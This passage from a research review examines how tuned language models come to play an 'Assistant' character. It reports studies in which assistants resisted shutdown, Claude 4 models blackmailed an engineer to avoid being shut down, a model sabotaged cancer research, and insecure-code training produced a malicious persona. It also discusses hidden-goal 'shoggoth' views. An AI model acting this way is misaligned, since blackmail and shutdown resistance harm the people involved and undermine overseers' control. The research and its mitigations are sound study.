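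The simplest examples are early assistants that needed no tuning. In 2021, researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's question and let a base model continue the text. By the mixture formula, these samples make it very likely that the next answer also comes from a helpful speaker. Post-training has a similar effect without the samples, because it changes the model's weights.

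The persona selection model also predicts how training on one narrow task will affect a model's other behavior. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people, although the code had nothing to do with that. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a stranger's program is probably unkind, so the training made a malicious Assistant more likely. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code, because anyone following instructions would have written it. In a similar experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

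The insecure code result is strong evidence because the code was the same in both versions and only what it implied about the writer changed. A model can also learn a character's behavior from descriptions alone. One model was trained on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

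### The void

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argued that the developers of the first assistants barely described this character. Understanding AI explains the problem by imagining an actor hired in mid-2022 to play a "helpful, honest, harmless AI assistant". The actor doesn't know whether to sound robotic, sarcastic or like HAL, and the models of the time had no more to go on. In nostalgebraist's view, developers chose some of the Assistant's traits, perhaps without much thought, and the models made up the rest. People then wrote about the resulting chatbots, and their writing became training data for the next generation.

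Some of what the models made up is easy to spot. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Other details come from stories about AI. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Because the opening already implied a secret goal, this isn't evidence that the model had one, but it suggests that the model draws on such writing when it portrays a sinister AI.

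In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist recommends that developers write the Assistant as deliberately as a novelist would and let its helpfulness follow from its personality. One reader replies that a fully coherent character is hard to write, so it may need further correction. The reader also points out that the character a model learns may not match the one its developers describe. For example, assistants say they wouldn't resist being shut down, but some have resisted in tests.

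The reader also suggests, as an experiment, training a model to be consistent with everything Abraham Lincoln wrote. If an assistant's oddities come from a thinly written character, the Lincoln model should have fewer of them.

### Without the chat template

If the Assistant is one character among many, it should usually disappear when the chat template does. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any template. The model closed a quotation mark and continued with the settings of a Jupyter notebook, a file type programmers use, as if the request were text stored in that file rather than something to answer. The researchers say that tuned models' output without a template generally looks very similar to a base model's, though they give no counts. Ono Filho's tuned Qwen model, which turned plain story openings into exams, fits this description.

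The model can also stop responding as the Assistant within the chat template. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a common placeholder in code, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python script. In 2023, researchers found that a chatbot asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times eventually produced text resembling its pre-training data.

These cases count against the idea that an agent with its own plans is hiding behind the Assistant. We might expect such an agent to appear when the Assistant is gone, but the model outputs a notebook file instead.

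### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character inside three tuned models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under five instructions, for 1,200 answers per role. The models also answered the questions as themselves.

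While a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each role, using only answers that a judge model accepted as in character. They then subtracted the average across all the roles from the average for the plain Assistant. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how Assistant-like its current state is.

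This direction was close to the one along which the roles differed most. The Assistant, reviewers and consultants were near one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were near the other. The order of the roles was very similar in all three models.

Pushing the activations away from the Assistant made the models less likely to describe themselves as AI systems. When Qwen was told to act as an economist, its replies normally named Alibaba as its developer, but after a push they gave São Paulo as its birthplace. A very strong push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, which resembles the conversations between copies of Claude that ended in spiritual bliss.

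To test whether the axis comes from post-training, Lu and colleagues extracted it from tuned models and used it to steer two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made them describe therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals more often, and people with a religious purpose less often. So the axis already represents something like "helpful human" before tuning, and post-training seems to add the idea of being an AI.

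In a second test, the base version of Gemma read the tuned model's answers, and the main differences between roles were nearly identical to those in the tuned model. This is weaker evidence, because the tuned model wrote the text. The base model might separate the roles differently in stories it wrote itself.

### Drift along the axis

Lu and colleagues next had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. All three tuned models stayed close to the Assistant when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI.

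The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just asked than on earlier turns. Practical requests were among the messages that kept models near the Assistant, which fits the finding of Luz de Araujo and colleagues that characters faded faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans.

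To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which changes a layer's activations h according to this rule:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 3. At position 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. At position 1, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and moves the model back to 3.

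They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They then tested the models with prompts that assign a harmful role, such as an extremist who promotes violence. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence.

None of those tests involved fiction. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, so a cap might make a narrator blander. It might also make a villain more helpful, which would worsen the role-play failures described in the previous section.

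### Playing a character and writing one

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Are My Names* that asking an assistant to be a character has different effects inside the model from asking it to write a story about one. They studied the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B and checked the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma produced 42,500 short texts as the plain Assistant, as one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), or as the writer of a story.

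Danilov and colleagues searched the model for features that made other speakers more like the Assistant when strengthened. For each feature, they calculated how its activity was divided among the settings. These are the average shares:

| Layer | Plain Assistant | Role-play | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (early) | 26% | 12% | 27% |
| 17 (middle) | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| 22 (late) | 47% | 15% | 0% |

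In the middle and late layers, the features were partly active in role-play but not in stories. Some of the Assistant therefore remains when the model plays Poppy, but not when it writes a story about a dog. In the early layer, the features were as active in stories as in the Assistant's own answers. Half of these early features make the Assistant comment on a task instead of doing it, so the early features may relate more to reading the request than to the characters.

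The difference between the settings may help explain why roles wear off, and it suggests that people who want a convincing villain should ask for a story rather than a conversation with him. But the evidence is limited. Only eight features qualified in the early layer, five in the middle layer and two in the late layer. The texts were also only 50 tokens long, so the Assistant might return later in a story.

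Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate the Assistant's detached manner from an immersed one that the model uses for roles and stories. Strong emotion from a user sometimes activated these features in an ordinary chat. Gemma became immersed at once, while Llama took several turns. When one user felt helpless about tiling a kitchen, Llama began with sensible advice, but by the tenth turn it was describing holding the user close and guiding the putty knife.

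### Effects of tuning beyond the Assistant

Even if characters in stories lack the Assistant's features, tuning can affect what happens to them. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message about a coin toss, which stopped just before the result. If the coin came up heads, the model would calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, one of its most preferred tasks in earlier tests. If it came up tails, the model would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time, "tails" 1% of the time, and something else the rest of the time.

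The message had 50 versions, which combined five preferred tasks, five disliked tasks and two ways of assigning them to the coin. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently favored the coin result that led to the preferred task. Its base model typically gave each result a chance of about 50%.

The model was completing the user's words, and a coin is no more likely to land on the side that leads to a dice puzzle. Post-training must therefore have changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The change may be a habit of avoiding dangerous text rather than a preference for pleasant tasks. When the same tuned model received the beginning of a recipe for anthrax, without a chat template, it always changed the subject. A model trained this firmly to avoid dangerous text might also avoid the word "tails" if a dangerous task follows from it. Repeating the experiment with two harmless tasks, one preferred and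 one disliked, would help to separate these explanations.

Post-training also creates features that the base model lacks. One study found that they made up less than 1% of all features. They often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions or chat-template markers. A small share of features can still have a large effect, as it did when Liu and colleagues switched off Llama's story features.

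### Four pictures of a tuned model

Marks and colleagues describe several views of what lies behind the Assistant, and say they are unsure which is right.

**An alien agent behind a mask.** On this view, the model has its own goals, which humans may be unable to understand. It plays the Assistant because doing so serves those goals, and it could stop. People often draw this agent as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.

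The **neutral simulation engine** view extends the simulator view to tuned models. In this view, the model runs characters as an operating system runs programs, and it has no goals of its own. Post-training can change the Assistant's traits or add something like a content filter without creating a new agent.

In what Marks and colleagues call the *router* view, a small mechanism learned in post-training chooses which character speaks. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could play a knowledgeable character who lies, or it could switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the user is deceived even though no character has lied.

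The model may act like an author, simulating a whole story in which the Assistant is one character whom the plot can change. In the TV series *Breaking Bad*, a chemistry teacher slowly becomes a drug lord. An Assistant in a similar story could be sincerely helpful at first and corrupt later, without having planned to change.

The Assistant may also be a role played by another humanlike character. This makes no difference if the character plays the role faithfully, but otherwise it might distort the Assistant's behavior to serve its own interests, as an actor playing Hamlet might use the part to argue for higher pay for actors.

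Marks and colleagues write mainly about chatbots. Applied to a long story, the four pictures suggest different things to look for:

| Picture | What would happen in a long story | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Alien agent | Unrelated stories serve the same hidden goal | The goal isn't one that the Assistant or the training text would suggest |
| Neutral engine | Characters follow their own goals, with some of the Assistant's traits leaking in | Suppressing the Assistant's features removes the bias |
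| Selector | Each voice is believable, but voices change when that suits what training rewarded | The model's internal state jumps at each change of voice |
| Author | Events favor a certain kind of plot, whatever the characters want | Luck and weather are biased too, even with the Assistant's features suppressed |

The coin toss fits at least three of these. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, which would fit the alien-agent view. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into the user's words, or the model may predict a world in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers.

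The old OpenAI model ended all its stories at wedding parties. This looks most like the work of an author, because no character was trying to arrange a wedding. The low conflict in the tuned Olmo 3 model's stories is harder to interpret, because gentle characters and a gentle author would produce much the same result.

Stories could provide a cleaner test than the coin. Researchers could stop third-person stories just before a chance event, such as a storm that might ruin either a wedding or a rival's harvest, and compare how a base model and its tuned version continue them without a chat template. They could then repeat the test while pushing the tuned model away from the Assistant. Leakage would be the likelier explanation if a bias disappeared, and the author view would gain support if it remained. An alien agent would be the hardest to confirm, because almost any pattern could serve an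 unknown goal.

The case that the assistant is a simulated character currently rests partly on simplicity. A base model can already simulate people with goals, and post-training trains it to act like a helpful person. Adapting that ability should be easier than building a new agent from nothing. But reinforcement learning can build agents from nothing, as it did with programs that learned Go and chess through self-play, so this argument gets weaker as developers use more reinforcement learning.

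Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they hadn't noticed the persona selection model becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew a lot. But in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist (2026) wrote that newer assistants seem less like one consistent person. Neither offers measurements. If the Assistant has become less consistent, something other than a character may be in control, or the character may only have become more varied.

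### Can stories about AI change the Assistant?

If models fill in the Assistant's character from what people write about AI, changing that writing should change the Assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. Two more got extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in difficult situations. These documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

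The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to design a successor that is loyal to its developers or to the AI itself. This table shows how often the base models chose the bad action:

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the extra documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
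| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters more because the researchers wrote the extra documents to match the scenarios in the first column. Good examples also helped with new scenarios, while bad examples made no difference there. Good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI. A model trained without any text about AIs in difficult situations may have little basis for predicting what a good AI would do.

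All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on more text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove a behavior more easily if the model has been trained on many examples of it. Bad examples had a lasting harmful effect only in some versions where the researchers added them late in training.

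Marks and colleagues cite this study as evidence that bad examples make the finished assistant worse, but that is true only of those versions. The study also used only small models, two-choice questions and post-training without reinforcement learning. Good examples didn't prevent the kind of broad change that training on insecure code can cause.

A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay had expected stories about AI to matter little, because post-training would overwhelm their influence. An example with invented numbers shows when this is right. Suppose a base model could simulate any of three characters as the Assistant, and tuning rules out any that don't fit the training chats.

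| Character | Before tuning | After tuning | Before tuning, with good stories | After tuning, with good stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind in every situation | 48% | 60% | 76% | 95% |
| Openly hostile | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Kind in chats, ruthless in a crisis | 32% | 40% | 4% | 5% |

Tuning removes the openly hostile character either way, as the commenter expected. But the other two characters can't be told apart in ordinary chats, so which one remains depends on pre-training.

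Something similar seems to have happened to Claude. In tests by Anthropic, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this mostly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats, while the tests gave the model tools and a crisis. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted the way it had learned to expect an AI in such a story to act. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

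They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. After ordinary chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less often, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which suggests that post-training doesn't always override the effects of earlier training text.

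Methods other than fiction also worked. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, but this reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Chats in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with far less text. The model seems to learn more from seeing why a character acts well than from the act alone, as one would expect if training teaches it who the character is.

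These methods could make a model worse at writing some fiction. A model trained on thousands of stories in which an AI in a crisis does the right thing may have more trouble writing a treacherous ship's computer. Researchers could check this by asking the model for a story with such a character before and after the training.

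## Which kind of model better predicts what people do over many steps?

Most fictional characters are people, and readers believe in them partly because they act as people do, which includes making mistakes, holding grudges and refusing good offers out of pride. Fiction alone offers no way to check the resemblance. If a model writes a heroine who forgives her brother after his third betrayal, nobody knows how many real sisters would have forgiven him. But psychologists and economists have run experiments that put thousands of people in the same situation and recorded what each of them did. A model can read the instructions those people received and one person's earlier choices, then predict that person's next choice. Researchers can compare the prediction with the recorded choice, so they don't need a judge to score it.

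### Psych-201

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of 25,906,599 responses by 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. Each record is a plain-text transcript of one person's whole session. In one experiment, people see strings of letters such as "bunkpunk" and press E if the string is an English word or R if it isn't. The person in the published example pressed R for "seaplane". Knowing English well would lead a model to predict E, so it has to allow for human error to predict this response.

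The researchers tested base and tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. They measured the negative log-likelihood of only the human responses in each transcript. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than its tuned version. The average effect was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for training on images.

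The gap between base and tuned models has grown across four generations of Qwen models. The effect of instruction tuning was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. The true effect of assistant-style training may be larger, because the training data for recent base models already includes some instruction data.

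All the models received the transcripts as plain text. This format gave the best results even for the instruction-tuned models, which did worse with their chat templates. On these tasks, then, the change in the weights from tuning is enough to make predictions worse, and the chat template makes them worse still.

### What does an effect of 0.11 mean?

These effects are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the individual scores vary:

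d = (average score of tuned model − average score of base model) / standard deviation

The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so a positive d means the tuned model did worse. Binz and colleagues calculated d for each experiment and then averaged the results. By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen score from the tuned model is worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

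A difference can be very consistent even when d is small. If the tuned model's score is 0.05 worse per response for every person, but some people are much harder to predict than others, so that scores have a standard deviation of 0.45, then d is only 0.11 even though the base model predicts every person better. Small differences also add up over many responses. Over 100 responses, a difference of 0.05 per response becomes 5, which means the base model gave the person's whole series of choices about 150 times the probability that the tuned model did.

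### Are tuned models only less random?

Tuned models often assign a very high probability to one answer, which worsens their negative log-likelihood when people choose that answer less often than predicted. Suppose 70% of people choose the left-hand option. A model that gives "left" a probability of 70% scores 0.61 per choice on average. One that gives it 95% scores 0.93, which is much worse, although both models rate "left" as the most likely answer.

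Accuracy, or how often a model's top answer matches the person's, can distinguish these cases. Both models in this example are 70% accurate. If overconfidence were the whole problem, tuned models would therefore be at least as accurate as base models. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that the tuned models were less accurate, so tuning had changed which answers the models favored. This doesn't show how much of the gap comes from overconfidence. Adjusting each model's temperature to fit the human data before comparing them would help measure that.

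The gap appeared in every kind of experiment, but its size varied. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports average gaps of 0.18 for experiments on language, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn the shortcuts and biases people reason with from human text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

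### Games with many rounds

A feud or a courtship depends on what the two people have already done to each other. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, studied decisions of this kind. They took 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families and had them predict 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game:

- In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round.
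- The persuasion game has 20 rounds, in each of which a seller who may know a product's quality describes it and the buyer decides whether to trust the description.
- In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can walk away to deal with someone else.
- The matrix games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, and a coordination game. People played each for ten rounds.

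The people played against language models, mostly without being told. At each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history, then recorded the probabilities it gave to words such as "accept" and "reject". In each comparison between a base model and a tuned model, the winner was the one whose probabilities correlated better with the people's decisions. The researchers left out comparisons in which either model put too much probability on irrelevant words or both predicted people badly. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons.

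About two in five comparisons involve Qwen models, so the comparisons aren't independent, but base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families. They won about five to one whether both models got plain text or both got the tuned model's chat template. Telling the models to act selfishly or emotionally made almost no difference, so prompts don't explain the result. With the selfish prompt, base models won 100 comparisons and lost six. As in the earlier finding that assistants play egoists poorly, telling a tuned model to be selfish didn't make up for its tuning.

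### Where the result reverses

Tuned models did better when there was no history:

| Decisions | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
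| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The first-round results for negotiation and persuasion are close enough to be chance, but those for bargaining, single games and lotteries are not.

Shapira and colleagues think that tuning teaches models what people approve of, which they call a *normative bias*. In a game played once, people behave fairly close to what theory recommends, a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. People's choices in these games had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, and the tuned models' predictions were closer to it than the base models' were (0.41 against 0.28). Over many rounds, people retaliate, return favors and try to protect their reputations, and theory describes their behavior less well.

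When a player who has received two insulting offers gets a decent one, the sensible move is to accept it. Many people would, but some would refuse out of spite. A model trained on answers that raters approved of may underestimate how many people refuse.

The reversal is good evidence that tuning doesn't simply damage a model, because a damaged model should do worse everywhere. But it could also arise because base models are better at using a player's earlier moves, which by the mixture formula are evidence about what kind of person is playing, whether or not that person's behavior is admirable. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether base models' advantage comes from the use of history or from something else. Comparing predictions for spiteful and unusually generous players would help separate the explanations, since a normative bias should hurt predictions mainly for the spiteful players.

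The reversal may also explain why Binz and colleagues found such a small gap for economic games. Psych-201 includes both the repeated matrix games and the single ones that Shapira and colleagues used, so opposite effects could partly cancel. The results for lotteries are harder to reconcile, because the gap in Psych-201 appeared in every domain, including risky choices. But the model usually sees a person's earlier choices in Psych-201, while the lottery test presented each problem alone.

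### Simulated users

Companies increasingly test assistants on simulated customers, and social scientists try out surveys on simulated respondents. Both usually ask a tuned model to play the person. In the dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models* (University of California, Berkeley), Kang (2026) argues that they should use base models instead.

Kang compared seven pairs of models on five collections of conversations. On Reddit comments, the tuned version of Qwen3 14B had a perplexity of 86, while its base version had 13. The difference was much smaller for Mistral Small, with 13 for the tuned version and 11 for the base, so different kinds of tuning worsen prediction by very different amounts.

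A travel-planning test is closer to fiction. The simulated user has a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating, and reveals them in conversation with a travel assistant. When the assistant opened by asking how the user was, the real person and the base model both replied that they were fine. The tuned model's reply added that the user was in town for the day and wanted somewhere safe from COVID with outdoor seating. On average, people expressed 0.9 wishes per message, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and tuned models 2.8 to 6.6. Characters who stated every motive at the first opportunity would not suit most novels. However, the tuned models had also been instructed to play the user, which may have encouraged them to work through the list.

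### Life stories as a source of identity

A base model can sound like anyone, so a researcher who wants it to answer 20 questions as the same person has to give it an identity. Kang does this with life stories that base models write themselves:

1. A base model answers the question "Tell me about yourself" thousands of times. In one answer, a person in their sixties remembers how their mother would spend their whole allowance at the grocery store because she couldn't resist the red roses.
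2. The researchers put each story before questions about age, income, education and so on, and sample several answers to each, because the story may not mention these things.
3. A program matches each real survey respondent to a story whose narrator has similar characteristics.
4. The base model reads the story and the respondent's characteristics, then answers the survey.

The researchers compared the answers with those of real Americans in surveys by the Pew Research Center. They used the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. These are the results for Llama 3 70B on a survey about food and medicine, where two random halves of the real respondents differ by 0.057:

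| Model | List of personal details | Short biography | Life story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.238 | 0.254 | 0.227 |
| Tuned | 0.422 | 0.462 | 0.413 |

Life stories helped a little, but using the base model helped far more. Kang says that life stories consistently beat the other methods, but they didn't in every case. With another base model, Mixtral 8x22B, short biographies came closer to the human answers than stories written this way did on two of the three surveys.

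Longer stories gave clearer gains in a later experiment, where base models wrote simulated people's answers to a series of interview questions about their childhood, neighborhood and politics, producing about 2,500 tokens per person. A tuned model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into unrelated web text, such as music credits. On a survey about political opponents, the simulated answers got closer to real people's as the stories grew from about 600 to 2,100 words. Rejecting inconsistent answers reduced the distance between simulated and real answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

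One of the surveys asked Americans how moral, intelligent and hard-working each party's supporters are. The gap in this table is the difference between how a party's own members rate it and how their opponents do:

| Respondents | Gap in ratings of Democrats | Gap in ratings of Republicans | Spread of answers about Democrats (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.0 |
| Base Mistral Small, list of details | 0.05 | 0.12 | 1.4 |
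| Base Mistral Small, long life story | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, life story plus expert analysis | 1.26 | 1.49 | 0.5 |

The last column is calculated from the gaps and their effect sizes. When given only a list of details, the base model barely distinguished the parties. The tuned GPT-4o came closest to the human gap, but its simulated people agreed with each other far too much, while the base model's disagreed too much. A novelist using GPT-4o would therefore get partisans who are accurate on average but all alike.

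Kang also simulated games in which people share money with supporters of their own party or the other one. In a 2014 human study, people gave their own side 0.68 more on average, and the simulated people gave 0.72 more. For a 2019 study, the figures were 2.40 and 2.38. The models' training data may have included descriptions of these studies, which would make the match less impressive.

In these games, the researchers reminded the model of each person's identity throughout the simulation. This made the simulated people steadier and brought the results closer to the human ones. This finding from base models is some evidence that repeating a character description helps in a long role-play.

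### Do personal details help to predict one person?

Binz and colleagues put an interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results. This barely changed the predictions (by between −0.02 and 0.02). Neither base nor tuned models benefited, even in experiments on how behavior changes with age.

The two projects measured different things, so this result need not contradict the success of life stories. Kang's simulated people match groups, but because they are invented, their stories can't be used to predict what a particular real person will do. A detail that helps a lot in describing a group may barely help predict what any one member will do. If 55% of older people and 45% of younger people choose the left-hand option, a model needs people's ages to get both groups right. But using age improves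 the average negative log-likelihood of its predictions for individuals only from 0.693 to 0.688.

The transcripts also contain better evidence than age: after 50 choices, they show how cautious a person is, and knowing the person's age adds little. In Kang's surveys, the model has no real answers to learn from, so it can rely only on the description. Short lists of details also made little difference in several of Kang's tests, and Binz and colleagues used a similar format. A useful next test would be to give models the participants' actual life stories and see whether these predict the participants' choices.

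In fiction, matching how groups of people behave may be enough at the start, because a new character only has to be a believable fisherman or widow. Later, the character has to be consistent with their past actions, and the evidence favors a model that uses that history well.

### Centaur

Post-training can make a model better at predicting people. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on human choices. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that the training data came from 160 psychological experiments. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's predictions improved by an average of 0.28 on Psych-201 tasks that were not in this data, about two and a half times the loss from instruction tuning. The standard error was 0.10, so the true gain is plausibly between about 0.1 and 0.5.

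A model's training objective therefore matters more than whether it is tuned. Centaur was trained to predict what people did, whereas assistants are trained to give answers that people like or that pass a test. Some of Centaur's gain may come from familiarity with the format, since its training transcripts looked like the test transcripts.

Later results are similar but less clear-cut. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that general-purpose models underestimate how much people differ, while models trained on behavior often do worse at predicting individuals. Training on more diverse data improved both. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) presented Chiron, a model trained to predict individuals and match groups at the same time. It predicted individual behavior up to 28.4% better than leading general-purpose models.

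### From choices to characters

In most of these tests, the model predicts a person's next choice from that person's real history. Doing this well doesn't show that the model could generate the whole sequence itself, but there is some evidence that a model that predicts well can also generate humanlike choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a test in which Centaur made its own choices in a two-stage gambling task. Some people in this task repeat whatever choice was just rewarded, and others work out how one stage leads to the next. Centaur's runs showed a similar mix.

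The choices are also much simpler than those in a novel. A model can accept an offer or press a key with one word, while a character who decides to leave a marriage has to do it in a particular way and at a particular moment. And characters aren't typical people. A base model that continues a thriller predicts what characters do in thrillers, where they keep secrets and run towards gunfire. It could predict the choices of laboratory volunteers very well and still write melodrama, because melodrama is common in its training text.

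*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that Centaur models behavior without cognition, since it would fit any sufficiently regular data, whether or not a mind produced them. This is a serious problem for a theory of the mind but a smaller one for fiction, because readers also see only what characters say and do. It matters when a plot puts someone in a situation unlike anything in the training data, where a model that has only learned patterns may have no basis for predicting what that person does.

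The games support a narrower claim about fiction. If tuned models underestimate retaliation and wounded pride once two people have a history, their characters should seem believable in the first scene and too reasonable by the tenth. The low conflict in the tuned Olmo 3 model's stories fits this pattern, as do the interactive stories in which a character's resistance turned into easy progress. But those studies didn't compare the characters with real people. Researchers could do that with a story about two sisters dividing an inheritance, using the same offers as a bargaining game. They could count how often each model's heroine turns down a fair offer after two insulting ones, and compare that with how often people did in the game.
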